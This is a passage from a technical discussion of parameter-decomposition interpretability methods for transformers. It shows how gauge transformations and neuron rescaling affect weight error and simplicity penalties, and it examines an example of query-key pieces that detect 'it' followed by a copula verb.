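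A gauge transformation of a head replaces W_Q by MW_Q and W_K by M^(-T)W_K. A piece u_c v_c^T of W_Q becomes (Mu_c)v_c^T, which still has rank one. The inner product of v_c with the input doesn't change, so neither does the predicted importance. With the same random factors, M cancels in the scores, so the losses that compare outputs also stay the same. The squared weight error can change, however. If M = 10I, any squared error in W_Q becomes 100 times as large, and any squared error in W_K becomes a hundredth as large.

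The other freedoms follow the same pattern. The table assumes that the read matrices have absorbed the normalization gains.

| Change to the weights | Outputs and importances | Squared weight error | Simplicity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating the stream | Same | Same | Same |
| Reordering heads or neurons | Same | Same | Same |
| Rotating a head's coordinates | Same | Same | Same |
| General M or N in a head | Same | Changes | Changes |
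| Rescaling a ReLU neuron | Same | Changes | Changes |

The last column applies only to the method of Braun and colleagues. They would like to penalize rank, which no invertible M can change, but rank is hard to optimize. They instead penalize the sum of the singular values, each raised to a power p below 1, and M can change this sum. In abx with p = 1/2, the penalty √a + √b is 3.15 at (a, b) = (2, 3), 3.45 at (6, 1) and 14.3 at (200, 0.03). Starting from rank-one pieces removes this dependence on M because it makes the simplicity penalty unnecessary.

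If the pieces add up exactly to the weights, the squared error is zero in every copy, and transforming the best exact decomposition of one copy gives the best exact decomposition of the other. Approximate decompositions can differ. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reduces the problem by treating whatever the pieces miss as one more part, whose removal must not harm the output either, but it still penalizes the squared size of this remainder. Training the pieces with Adam can also lead to different solutions on two copies, even where the losses agree. Decomposing a model and a transformed copy, undoing the transformation, and comparing the results would show how large the differences are.

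*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* applies the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. One piece of a query matrix is active on certain copula verbs, such as "is". Together with a particular piece of the key matrix, it detects "it" followed by such a verb. The two pieces interact through the inner product of their u vectors, which M and M^(-T) leave unchanged, although the vectors' lengths and angles are arbitrary. The finding is therefore about a pair, like the finding that a head writes what a neuron reads, and it holds in every equivalent copy of the model.

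The method does depend on how a computation is spread over layers. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that it may assign a higher rank to a network that spreads a computation over several layers than to one that carries out essentially the same computation in a single layer. They would prefer a measure of simplicity that ignores this difference. No gauge freedom moves a computation between layers, so such a measure would have to meet a stronger requirement than gauge invariance, closer to the strict reading of step 1.

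It is also unclear how far the readable results extend. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports that the adversarial version's decompositions of larger models are uninterpretable and work poorly for editing. The freedoms in the table are the same in small and large models, so they would not explain such a failure.
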